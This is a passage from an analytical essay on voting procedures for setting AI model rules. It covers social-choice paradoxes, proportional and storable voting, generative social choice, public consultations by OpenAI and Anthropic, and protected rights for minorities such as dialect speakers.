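This arrangement would suit an AI developer that discovers a dangerous behavior and cannot wait for a consultation. It is risky for a minority, because the rule can harm them for up to a year before anybody votes. The automatic lapse at least stops the authorities from keeping a challenged law in force by delaying the vote.

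### When waiting helps a minority

Delay alone does little to help people who don't know about a proposal or cannot reach each other. They need notice of the exact text and the date of the vote, and they need a way to organize. The Swiss government must announce the date at least four months ahead, according to ch.ch. Participants in the 2023 experiment had no way to find each other, so an extra month would hardly have helped them.

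Someone with authority must also answer the objection while the text can still change. Under the Belgian procedure, the cabinet must give reasons and the house can vote on an amended bill. The Swiss naturalization studies suggest that a duty to give reasons can matter. But a developer could meet that duty with a form letter. This would be harder if the developer had to address each objection and the objectors could put their own alternative on the ballot.

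Delay harms a minority when the existing rule is the problem. If the assistant already refuses to answer in dialect, a compulsory three-year procedure prolongs the refusals by three years, even if most people would already vote to repeal the rule. Belgium's alarm bell can also delay changes a minority wants, because the Dutch language group can use it against a bill that French speakers support. Organizers could avoid much of this harm by requiring the full waiting period only for new restrictions and allowing a quick vote to lift existing ones. They would then have to decide beforehand which proposals count as restrictions, as they would with unequal thresholds.

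### Whether discussion changes minds

The argument for delay assumes that people sometimes change their minds when they hear the other side. In the largest experiment with AI on this subject, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues recruited 5,734 participants in the UK to test the Habermas Machine (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

Members of small groups each wrote their opinion on a social or political question. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. A simulated election then picked the winner, using a voting rule that critics consider too majoritarian. The members read the winning statement and wrote critiques, which the system used to revise it.

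Slightly more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Participants also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased, and their views moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the exercise in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population.

The findings on minorities are mixed. The researchers estimated how strongly each opinion influenced the wording of the statement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), by members of the same team, reports that the first drafts weighted minority views roughly in proportion to their share of the group, and that the revised drafts gave them more weight. But *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI tools for deliberation, notes that support tended to rise more for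 majority positions than for minority ones.

The dialect speakers might therefore get a sympathetic paragraph and still lose the vote, perhaps by more than before. They need to win over 286 people, which is a lot to expect from any discussion, and in this experiment opinion tended to move against them.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that agreement should not be the goal of deliberation. The objection is fair when a minority has good reasons to keep disagreeing. If success is measured by convergence, the process will also be judged a success when the minority gives up.

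It isn't clear how well these results would hold up elsewhere. Researchers have discussed the Habermas Machine a good deal in 2025 and 2026, but no independent team seems to have repeated the main experiment. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested a different tool, an AI assistant that suggested better ways for people to phrase their messages in an online political argument. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, and both sides became more willing to let opponents speak, but nobody's policy positions changed. That willingness has some value for a minority, though it doesn't win votes.

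### Opinions that shift from day to day

Opinions can also move without much persuasion. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), many of the teams found that public views changed often, "even day-to-day". OpenAI gives no figures, so it is hard to tell real changes of mind from differences between samples or careless answers. In any case, a narrow result on one day is weak evidence of what the public wants.

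In every session that one of the teams ran, a few people felt strongly that an AI assistant should never refuse certain questions, but they were always too few to affect a majority vote. Day-to-day changes in opinion don't help a group that loses by a wide margin.

Requiring a proposal to win two separate votes would guard against accidental results. Suppose a proposal's true support is 48%, and about two thirds of single votes land within three points of that figure. The proposal would win one vote about 25% of the time, but would win two independent votes about 6% of the time.

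However, a compulsory second vote works much like a slightly higher threshold. It mostly hurts proposals with narrow majorities, including those a minority has only just managed to get through. A proposal with 52% support, like the one for replies in dialect, would win a single vote about 75% of the time but win both of two votes only about 56% of the time. The standard-language rule, with 78.5% support, would pass almost every time.

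A repeated vote can be more useful if the text changes between the votes. In June 2008, 53% of Irish voters rejected the EU's Lisbon Treaty. The other member states then gave Ireland guarantees on taxation, military neutrality and abortion, and in October 2009 the treaty passed with 67%. Some opponents saw this as asking people again until they gave the right answer, but the first vote had at least obliged the other member states to negotiate.

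### Quick consultations and slower assemblies

The Swiss timetable is far too slow for AI. An initiative launched in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, would typically have come to a vote around the end of 2026 if its backers had used the full period for collecting signatures. Developers now release new models every few months, so voters would be deciding on rules for products that no longer exist.

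Landemore proposed a way to avoid this in 2026. She would start with a global consultation, run by AI models on the platforms people already use, and within months have a draft with a short list of what a large share of humanity wants AI to do and never do. The speed is plausible, since Anthropic had an AI interviewer question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week in 2025.

In a second stage, participants would meet online to discuss the draft and replace parts of it. In the third, local and national citizens' assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would feed their results into a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace what came before. If time runs short, there would at least be a first draft.

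Landemore acknowledges that the first stage relies on users of a few AI products, who are not a representative sample, and that the models summarizing their answers tend to understate the world's moral diversity. She suggests having several models debate the draft and breaking down the results by region so that real disagreements stay visible. Regional results would still hide a minority spread across many regions, as cantonal results do.

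Landemore defends a flawed first draft by noting that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected this without throwing the constitutions away. But such corrections can be slow. In Switzerland it took 123 years. Landemore wants the slower stages to take over before the first draft becomes entrenched, but her proposal sets no deadline for this. If the money or interest ran out after the first stage, the interim text would stay in place.

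### A schedule with an expiry date

An expiry date would prevent that, because the rule would lapse unless people voted to keep it. Organizers could combine an expiry date with the Swiss and Belgian devices in a schedule of about nine months.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Start | The organizers publish the proposed rule, the date of the vote and examples of how the model behaves now |
| Weeks 1 to 6 | Participants discuss the rule, and any 18 of them can submit a counter-proposal |
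| Week 8 | The developer answers each objection in writing, and the drafters can amend the rule |
| Week 10 | First vote, with a deciding question if both texts pass |
| Months 3 to 8 | The winning text applies as an interim rule, and the organizers publish how it affects different groups of users |
| Month 9 | Second vote, after which the rule expires unless a majority renews it |

Suppose the standard-language rule gets its 785 votes in week 10 and the dialect speakers' counter-proposal gets its 520. Both pass, so the deciding question determines which one wins. If the 480 people who rejected the counter-proposal choose the original, the counter-proposal needs 501 of its 520 supporters to prefer it, so it will almost certainly lose.

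During the interim period, the dialect speakers can collect cases in which the assistant answered people in a language they struggle to read. If these cases persuade 100 of the 480 to accept the counter-proposal, it will need 501 of the 620 supporters to prefer it, or about 81%. That share is still difficult to reach, but it is no longer close to unanimity.

Expiry also shifts the effort from the dialect speakers, who would otherwise have to campaign for repeal, to the rule's supporters, who have to come back and vote. Many of those supporters care very little about the rule. If all 215 opponents return, the rule expires unless at least 216 of the 785 supporters do too. This favors the group with stronger feelings, but it also favors people with more free time. Organizers could avoid that by drawing a new random sample for the second vote, but the new participants would have missed the earlier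 discussion.

An interim rule's expiry date has to apply to the model as well as to the text. If the developer has already trained a model on the rule, deleting its text will not undo the training. It would be safer to put interim rules in the model's standing instructions, which the developer can change in a day, and to train on them only after the second vote. The organizers should also say beforehand which behavior returns when a rule expires.

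Rules that protect a minority should probably not expire in the same way, or the minority would have to defend them every nine months. And if supporters of an expired restriction can propose it again the following week, the dialect speakers will have to keep campaigning against it. The Swiss constitution forbids parliament to renew an urgent law that voters have rejected. Organizers could likewise keep an expired restriction off the ballot for a year or two, unless its supporters propose a substantially different text.

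## Voting rule by rule: contradictory texts and permanent losers

A model specification may contain dozens of rules. If people vote on each rule separately, the finished text can contradict itself or displease most voters, even if every vote is fair.

### Three votes that most people lose

Suppose five people vote on three rules.

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Votes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | No | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
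| Voter 2 | No | Yes | No | 2 of 3 |
| Voter 3 | Yes | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| Voter 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Voter 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Result | Passes 3–2 | Passes 3–2 | Passes 3–2 | |

Each rule has a majority, yet three of the five voters each oppose two of the three rules. Voters 4 and 5 need only one more vote to pass each rule, and a different voter provides it each time. This is Anscombe's paradox, named after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025) use the same example in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* and point out that the package would lose 3–2 to a text that rejects all three rules.

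The paradox requires fairly close votes. It cannot occur if the winning sides average at least three quarters of the vote, because at most a quarter of all individual votes are then on a losing side. For over half the people to lose over half their votes, more than a quarter would have to be. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) shows that the paradox also cannot occur if every pair of voters disagrees on less than about 41% of the issues. A divided public is unlikely to meet that condition.

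The 2023 experiment was probably safe because its cut-off was strict. With the two opinion groups that Huang and colleagues found, a statement needed the agreement of at least about 82% of all participants to reach the cut-off score of 0.723, so at most 36% of participants could have withheld agreement from more than half of the accepted statements. Simple majorities would give no such assurance.

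Voting on the whole text at once avoids Anscombe's paradox, but it can pass a text even when most of its parts lack majority support. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) gives an example in which three of five voters support a package of three proposals, although only one of the proposals has a majority. Large packages do slightly more good than harm on average, but someone who controls their contents can use them to defeat the majority on most issues. This is another reason to care about who writes the drafts when voters choose between two complete texts.

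### Principles that imply a behavior most people reject

Separate votes can also produce a contradiction. Suppose three equally large groups vote on two principles and on the behavior that follows from them.

| | The assistant should use the language each person understands best | For some people, that language is a dialect | The assistant should answer some people in dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
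| Group 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Group 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Result | Adopted by two thirds | Adopted by two thirds | Rejected by two thirds |

Voting rule by rule can produce a contradictory text even when every group's votes are consistent. This is called the discursive dilemma, and it can arise with only three voters and three questions. Goodin and List's proposal to let judges draw conclusions from adopted rules avoids the problem only if both principles win more than two thirds of the vote and overturning a conclusion requires a two-thirds majority.

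The organizers could ask only about the principles and derive the behavior from them, but then the assistant would answer in dialect against the wishes of two thirds of participants. They could instead ask only about the behavior, but the text would then contain no reasons and give little guidance on new cases. Whoever chooses the questions can therefore determine the outcome, perhaps without realizing it.

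*Beyond Preferences* (2026) evaluates AI constitutions partly by their coherence, meaning whether their principles contradict each other. Organizers should check for contradictions before training a model, but if they find one, they still need a way to decide which majority to overrule.

Sometimes the dilemma cannot arise. If the organizers can line up an odd number of voters so that, on every question, all the yes votes are at one end, the person in the middle is always in the majority. The collective answers then match that person's answers, and are consistent if that person's are. Such a lineup might exist for a single dispute between cautious and permissive users, but it is unlikely to exist for a whole specification.

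### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The cycle among three wordings in the discussion of supermajorities showed that majorities can be inconsistent even without logical links between questions. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no other way of combining rankings fully solves this. Suppose a finite group of at least two voters ranks at least three options, with ties allowed. No rule can turn every possible combination of rankings into one complete and consistent collective ranking while meeting all three of these conditions:

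- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- The collective ranking of any two options depends only on how voters rank those two.
- There is no voter whose preferences always prevail.

The theorem applies to any attempt to rank several wordings of a rule. The Borda count and the Schulze rule both break the second condition, so adding a losing wording can change which of the others wins. The theorem doesn't apply to a yes-or-no vote on one rule, so it doesn't restrict double majorities, signature thresholds or supermajorities for such votes. It also doesn't apply to group-aware consensus, because participants agree or disagree with statements rather than ranking them. But votes on one statement can still change another's score by changing how participants are grouped.

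### Honest votes and private choices

In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a limit on voting rules that let voters rank the options in any order, always pick one winner without using chance, and allow at least three options to win. Under any such rule, either one voter dictates the result or a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

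This covers every such method of choosing one of ten wordings, including those that pick a winner from the proportional veto core, but not a vote between two options. Under a simple majority, a supermajority or a double majority with fixed groups, a supporter can never do better by voting no. With a turnout quorum, however, opponents may do better by staying home than by voting no.

Voting on many rules separately is safe only if people's views on each rule don't depend on which other rules pass. For example, someone may want replies in dialect only if the assistant also offers a translation. That person has to guess whether the translation rule will pass before deciding how to vote on the dialect rule.

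In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen proved a result about private choices, known as the liberal paradox. It shows that no rule can choose an option for every possible set of preferences while meeting two conditions. The first is that the rule never chooses an option if everyone prefers another available one. The second is that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options, such as two settings for their own assistant.

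Suppose an assistant can swear in its replies to Anna, to Ben or to neither. Anna dislikes swearing but would rather put up with it herself than have Ben hear it. Ben likes swearing and would like it even more if Anna had to hear it.

- Anna's right over her own replies rules out "Anna", because she prefers "neither".
- Ben's right over his own replies rules out "neither", because he prefers "Ben".
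- Both prefer "Anna" to "Ben", which rules out "Ben".

No option is left. The paradox limits personal settings and protected rights, and a similar conflict can arise between communities that write their own rules. It doesn't affect simple majorities, thresholds or double majorities, because they don't give any individual the final say. Organizers can avoid the paradox by ignoring people's preferences about other people's private conversations. That seems right for swearing, but less so for a conversation about how to defraud somebody.

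### How a group loses every vote

A group can lose every vote even when no paradox arises. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) notes that if a fixed 51% of voters always agree, they get their way on 100% of decisions. Suppose the 700 members of group A and the 300 dialect speakers vote as opposing blocs on 20 rules. Group A wins all 20 votes by 700 to 300, and each vote meets all of May's conditions.

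The dialect speakers can't benefit from shifting alliances here, because the same people oppose them each time. Chandak and colleagues simulated voters split into blocs of one third and two thirds, and found that choosing the most popular option each time left the least satisfied quarter of voters with almost nothing they approved of.

A veto could let the dialect speakers block the worst rules but not adopt any of their own. Sharing influence over the whole text in proportion to group size would let them decide about six of the 20 rules, since they make up 30% of participants.

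### Choosing principles in proportion to support

Computer scientists have worked out several versions of this idea for electing committees, and organizers can apply them to principles. Suppose *n* people approve or disapprove of possible principles, from which the organizers will choose *k*. The chosen list satisfies justified representation if, whenever at least *n* ÷ *k* people all approve of the same principle, the list includes at least one principle that at least one of those people approves of.

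The 2023 experiment's constitution had room for 95 distinct ideas. With 1,000 participants and 95 places, *n* ÷ *k* is about 10.5, so 11 people who agree on a principle are enough. With the 1,094 people in the experiment's raw data, it would take 12.

This guarantee is weak because a group has no complaint if even one member approves of one principle on the list. Nearly everyone approves of honesty, so a list that includes it leaves the dialect speakers with almost no claim to anything else.

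Extended justified representation entitles larger groups to more representation. If the 300 dialect speakers all approve of the same 28 or more principles, at least one speaker must approve of at least 28 of the 95 principles on the list. Principles that everybody likes count toward the 28, but organizers could prevent this by adopting the uncontroversial principles first and applying the method only to disputed ones.

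Proportional approval voting (PAV) is one method that meets the extended condition. Each person adds 1 point to a set's score for the first decision in it that they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the organizers choose the set with the highest total. For the 20 disputed rules, giving the dialect speakers a sixth win adds 300 ÷ 6 = 50 points and subtracts 700 ÷ 15, or about 47, because group A loses its fifteenth win. A seventh adds about 43 and subtracts 50, so the highest-scoring set gives group A 14 wins and the dialect speakers 6.

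Chandak and colleagues applied PAV to ballots from US elections for both candidates and ballot measures. In 14 Colorado counties and one in California, it would have spread satisfaction more evenly than the existing method while barely lowering the average. It is less clear how voters would react if a measure with majority support failed because that majority had already won enough other measures.

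Proportionality can also be impossible when rules are linked. Suppose two people vote on two proposals, one to make the standard language the default and one to make dialect the default, and exactly one has to pass. Each person wants a different default. An equal division would give each person one decision, but whichever default wins, one person gets both decisions and the other gets neither. Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro (2024), in *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions*, therefore count a group's complaint only if the group can propose changes that leave a workable text. Even then, they can guarantee their proportionality conditions only for restricted kinds of linked decisions.

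### Giving more weight to people who lost before

If the organizers hold votes over several months, they can adjust people's weights as they go. Lackner and Maly (2021) study such methods in *Perpetual Voting*. In one based on PAV, each person's weight is 1 ÷ (1 + number of past wins). The table shows what happens when group A and the dialect speakers oppose each other every time.

| Vote | Group A's weighted total | Dialect speakers' weighted total | Winner |
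|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 300 | Group A |
| 2 | 350 | 300 | Group A |
| 3 | 233 | 300 | Dialect speakers |
| 4 | 233 | 150 | Group A |
| 5 | 175 | 150 | Group A |
| 6 | 140 | 150 | Dialect speakers |

After ten votes the score is 7 to 3, which matches the sizes of the groups.

A voting rule can also increase people's weight each time they lose. But Lackner and Maly prove that a rule based only on the number of losses cannot guarantee proportional results, even when the same groups vote on the same options every time. Rules based only on wins or only on losses also allow losing streaks of any length. Another method adds 1 to a person's weight after each loss and resets it to 1 after a win. This limits losing streaks, but for a thousand voters the limit is still 1,997 losses in a row.

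Uncontroversial votes can also distort the weights. Suppose the organizers begin with nine rules that everyone supports. Everybody's weight falls to a tenth, so the dialect speakers start the disputed votes with a total weight of 30 against 70. They get their first win in the fifteenth disputed vote instead of the third. An organizer could delay a minority's first win by putting uncontroversial questions on the ballot, probably without anyone noticing.

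People can also manipulate their own weights by voting against a rule that is certain to pass. The organizers need to keep the same participants and record how each voted, which conflicts with ballot secrecy and with drawing a fresh sample for each round.

### Storable votes

Proportional methods don't measure how much people care about each rule, so the dialect speakers might win six minor rules and lose the one about language. With storable votes, each person gets a stock of votes to divide among several decisions, so a minority can concentrate its votes on what matters most to it.

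Suppose each person has four votes to distribute among four disputed rules. The 215 opponents of the standard-language rule put all their votes against it, for a total of 860, which leaves them no say on the other three rules. If the 785 supporters spread their votes evenly, they cast only 785 for the language rule and lose. But if 76 of them each move one vote from another rule to the language rule, it passes by 861 to 860.

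Casella, Palfrey and Riezman point out in *Minorities and Storable Votes* that the minority wins only when the majority cares much less. They find that storable votes raise total satisfaction or lower it only slightly, compared with simple majority voting. In their experiments, minorities won about as often as the theory predicted.

Casella and Gelman (2008) propose a simpler version for referendums, in which everyone has one ordinary vote on each proposal and one bonus vote to add to any one of them. The bonus vote would not be enough for the dialect speakers. The 215 opponents would cast 430 votes against 785, and even a united bloc of 300 would lose by 600 to 700. A minority without allies must make up more than a third of the voters to win this way.

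*Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) uses data from student elections to estimate the effect of a bonus vote. When a minority felt especially strongly, it had a 15 to 30% chance of winning at least one contest. When it won, there was an 85 to 95% chance that total welfare rose. The bonus vote was hypothetical, so students didn't have to decide how to use it in a real election.

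Storable votes treat everyone equally and need no data on groups. But members have to coordinate, as with joint vetoes, and also guess where the other side will put its votes.

### Generative social choice

All these methods need a list of proposals, and a minority may find nothing on it worth supporting. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write new statements based on what participants say in their own words. The result is a slate, a short list of statements that together should represent everyone.

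The procedure chooses statements in rounds. If five statements are to represent 100 people, each has to represent 20 of them. The model looks for a statement whose lowest rating within some group of 20 would be as high as possible. It adds that statement to the slate, sets aside the 20 people who like it most, and repeats the process with the rest.

Fish and colleagues prove that the resulting slate satisfies balanced justified representation, provided the model writes the best possible statements and predicts people's ratings perfectly. "Balanced" means that each statement represents an equal number of people, so one popular principle can't count as representation for everyone. The property also guarantees that if 20 people are all assigned statements they rate below a given level, no statement exists that all 20 would rate at or above that level.

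To see why, suppose there were such a group, and consider the first round in which one of its members was set aside. Everyone in the group was still available when that round began, so the model could have written the statement they all wanted. It must therefore have chosen a statement that satisfied 20 people at least as well. The member who was set aside was one of those 20 and so received a statement at or above that level, which contradicts the assumption.

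In November 2023 Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. Another 100 rated a slate of five statements based on the answers, and 93 of them said that one statement captured their opinion "mostly" or "perfectly". The result is encouraging, but the subject was easy. Four of the five statements stress privacy and none opposes personalization outright, so there may have been few dissenters for the slate to leave out.

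Abortion was a harder test. A model predicted people's ratings of statements it had not seen them rate, and ordered pairs of ratings correctly 87% of the time. The researchers also checked whether participants would have preferred statements from a comparison slate. The largest group with a shared complaint had five members, and a valid objection needed 20. That check covered only a few alternatives, so it can't prove that the slate met the guarantee.

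For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest also asking participants to vote on each other's statements, and adopting the slate only if those votes reveal no violation. This would be a sensible precaution, especially for groups whose views a model predicts badly.

In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) extend the method to handle a limit on total length and a model that makes mistakes. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, their condition gives the first view nine tenths of the words, because two statements of equal length would be misleading. On four datasets of drug reviews and Polis comments, their system did better than four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality.

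### One model and conflicting principles

Like other summaries of opinion, the slates in generative social choice can contain statements that contradict each other. If the slate for a specification has seven statements in favor of the standard language and three in favor of dialect, it represents the participants fairly but doesn't settle which one the AI should reply in.

Training probably won't divide the model's behavior in proportion to people's preferences. Suppose a developer trains on pairs of answers to messages in dialect, and 70% of the comparisons favor the standard language. A model rewarded for the preferred answer will tend to use the standard language nearly every time, because in each conversation that answer is more likely to be preferred.

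Chandak and colleagues found something similar with data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. They trained one model on equal samples from 197 countries and compared it with separate country models that voted on each decision. On 100 decisions chosen for high disagreement, the pooled model picked the option with the most country votes 84% of the time. The proportional voting rules spread satisfaction more equally. This supports Caputo's suspicion that models lean toward majority views, although the majority here was of countries.

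Vaguer wording can hide the conflict. Caputo describes a test in which Anthropic replaced a detailed constitution with roughly one principle, that the AI should do what is good for humanity. The model was fairly well aligned, and better at recognizing harmful content than one trained on human feedback. But people who disagree about dialect can all endorse that principle, and the model's training, rather than their votes, would then determine how it handles dialect.

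More precise rules often work better. "Use the standard language" and "use dialect" conflict, but "reply in the language the user writes in" gives most people what they want. Precision won't help with a question such as whether the assistant should put individual liberty before the common good, because people disagree about what it should do in the same situation.

### Several defaults or one

A developer could also offer several texts instead of one. Each community might get its own default behavior, users could choose from a menu, or the assistant might adapt to each person automatically.

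The main argument for letting users choose is that fewer people have to lose. If 700 people get answers in the standard language and 300 in dialect, nobody needs a veto or a bonus vote. The choice can also reflect how strongly people feel, since those who care can change the setting and others can ignore it. People may also value that control for its own sake. In the 2023 survey on personalization, one of the five statements called for users to control how far personalization goes and what data they supply.

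Privacy is one of the main objections to an assistant that adapts automatically. It has to infer who belongs to a minority, and it may guess wrong or reveal something the person wanted to hide. For example, someone whose surname is common among dialect speakers may not speak the dialect. A visible setting avoids this but helps only people who find it. Personalization could also confirm people's existing opinions, which matters more for political questions than for language.

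Writing a separate text for each community also multiplies the work. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a participatory process for writing the constitutions of "sovereign" models and asks who should be the custodian of such a document. It also warns that a constitution that is too fluid loses its function. Each community would have to choose its own custodian, and a small community may not have enough people to keep its text up to date.

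Offering several defaults, like personal alignment, works better for matters that mainly affect the user than for rules that protect third parties. But somebody has to decide which matters mainly affect the user. The standard-language rule includes the word "always", and 785 of the thousand participants voted for it, so they might also vote against letting users choose the reply language.

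## After the vote: developer review, protected rights and model compliance

Suppose most participants vote to let users choose the reply language. Nothing changes for the dialect speakers until the developer adopts the result and trains a model that follows it. Even then, the same majority could take the choice away at the next vote unless some guarantee prevents that.

### OpenAI's public consultation of 2025

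The best-documented case of a developer acting on public input is OpenAI's collective alignment project of August 2025. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third in the United States. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where reasonable people disagree, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking, but did not read the Model Spec.

OpenAI also had a reasoning model read the specification and rank the same responses. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

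The 80% figure offers limited reassurance because it measures agreement with one model's reading of the text. OpenAI concedes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading. An average also doesn't show who disagrees. The standard-language rule has 78.5% support, close to OpenAI's figure, even though most dialect speakers reject it.

OpenAI turned the biggest gaps into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. In the other, a model drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the crowd's. OpenAI did not take the finished proposals back to the participants.

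Staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the rankings could not reveal. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describe three of the decisions.

| Proposal | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns | Adopted as a clarification |
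| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences, which many participants favored | Rejected because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults, which a large share supported | Deferred for more research and product work |

The deferral did not last long. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would allow erotica for adults (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). But OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* still prohibit individualized or segmented campaign messages, even if a person reviews them before they go out.

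So the review can stop even popular proposals. The refusal on political targeting seems right, because someone who ranks four responses to one prompt has no reason to think about a campaign that sends a million of them. But only the company has this veto, and minorities have no equivalent. OpenAI says that it focused on preferences "shared across the crowd", so a demand that came only from dialect speakers would probably not have become a proposal. It also says that changes are less likely for rules higher in its hierarchy, so the public has the least influence over the rules that users cannot switch off.

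A developer could bind itself without giving up all control. Before the vote, it could list the grounds on which it may refuse a result, such as illegality or a specific safety risk, and promise to adopt any other result by a fixed date. Someone outside the company would have to judge whether a refusal fits the list, because the company could otherwise cite "safety" to reject anything it dislikes.

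### What the participants' criteria reveal about disagreement

In January 2026 OpenAI published *CoVal*, a dataset of the reasons behind people's choices. Dong and colleagues tested their veto rules on this dataset. Participants rated six ready-made criteria for each prompt from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this") and could add their own (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

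The full version of the dataset keeps criteria that contradict each other. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants. One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion is that the model should leave out moral or religious commentary unless asked, and another is that it should include the Islamic context that explains why people there accept the practice. The core version contains neither, so it leaves the question open, as the text from the 2023 experiment did with the conflict between liberty and the common good.

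The ratings capture how strongly people feel, which a yes-or-no vote cannot. Suppose 11 people rate a criterion +4 and five rate it −10. The average is slightly below zero, so five strong objections outweigh 11 mild endorsements. If the 11 rate it +6 instead, the average is +1, and the criterion counts as something the model should do. The average is then the same as if all 16 people had rated it +1, so it doesn't show the five strong objections. People who expect others to exaggerate also have a reason to rate everything at the extremes.

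The scoring formula for the full version gives unusually high weight to criteria that only one person rated. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 scores the same as one that 16 people rated 5 on average.

To test the scores, OpenAI had 982 people rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. An average is easier to predict than individual preferences. Hitzig and colleagues accept that when preferences are split, any single score "necessarily encodes a particular compromise".

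The full and core versions did almost equally well on this test, but that doesn't show that the discarded criteria were unimportant. The test rewards agreement with the crowd, so a minority's criterion could be dropped without lowering the result.

### Who wrote Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution names Amanda Askell as its main author. It also credits Joe Carlsmith with writing and revising many parts, and several colleagues with significant contributions. The public did not vote on it, so no double majority or veto could have applied.

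When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the 2023 experiment, on respect for disability rights. This is a real gain for a minority, but an insecure one, because Anthropic can change its principles without anyone else's consent. It replaced the whole list with the 2026 document.

Since then, neither developer appears to have held a public vote whose result it promised to adopt. Anthropic collected opinions in interviews with nearly 81,000 Claude users, but the interviews did not decide any rules. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was still investing in collective alignment, but did not commit to a particular procedure.

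### What Swiss voters cannot do

A protected right is one that the voting procedure may not remove. Switzerland has few of these at the national level. Under Article 139 of the constitution, parliament must declare an initiative wholly or partly invalid if it breaches mandatory international law, a small core of rules that no state may set aside, such as the bans on torture, slavery and genocide. In 1996 parliament invalidated an initiative on asylum because it would have sent refugees back to countries where they faced persecution.

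Peremptory law does not cover most rights. The ban on minarets reached the ballot because its limits on religious freedom did not breach that law. Parliament also decides whether an initiative is valid, and its members are elected by the voters who signed it.

Swiss courts have limited power after a vote because Article 190 of the constitution requires them to apply federal statutes, even unconstitutional ones. The Federal Court ended secret ballots on citizenship and forced Appenzell Innerrhoden to let women vote, but those cases concerned municipalities and a canton. It cannot strike down a federal statute in the same way. Article 190 also requires courts to apply international law, and the Federal Court has sometimes put the European Convention on Human Rights ahead of a statute. In 2018, 66% of voters rejected an initiative that would have given the Swiss constitution priority over most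 treaties.

Swiss minorities therefore rely on a narrow list of absolute limits, a treaty the country could leave, and the restraint of other voters. An AI consultation that copied only the ban on breaching peremptory law would protect almost nobody, because that law prohibits acts such as torture and slavery, which few proposed chatbot rules involve.

### Rules that users and businesses cannot change

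Developers already set some rules that users of their models can't change. Most of OpenAI's hard rules limit what users can do to others, so they are more like criminal law than a bill of rights.

OpenAI has also promised that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never deliberately use hidden instructions to compromise the model's objectivity. That protects users from the company as long as the company keeps its promise.

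Anthropic's constitution lists protections for users that businesses building on Claude cannot override. Claude should refuse to take part in illegal discrimination against users or to demean them in ways they would not want, and it should tell them what it cannot help with so they can look elsewhere. These protections are more relevant to minorities than the constitution's absolute prohibitions, which mostly concern catastrophes such as mass-casualty weapons.

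These protections would help a dialect speaker at the tax office only a little, because the office could probably insist on the standard language, though it could not have the assistant mock the way people write. The constitution discusses a similar case in which a business asks for replies only in formal English and a user writes in French. Claude should consider whether the business meant to rule out other languages or merely wanted a formal tone. If that remains unclear, it might answer in both languages. This is sensible for an ambiguous instruction, but it gives the user no right to another language if the business clearly requires English.

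These rules bind users and businesses, and in Anthropic's case sometimes protect one from the other, but they do not bind the developer.

### Who should decide which rights are protected

If voters choose the protected rights by simple majority, the majority decides which rights minorities keep. But a developer making the choice will tend to leave out rights that are expensive to honor, such as good service in languages with few speakers.

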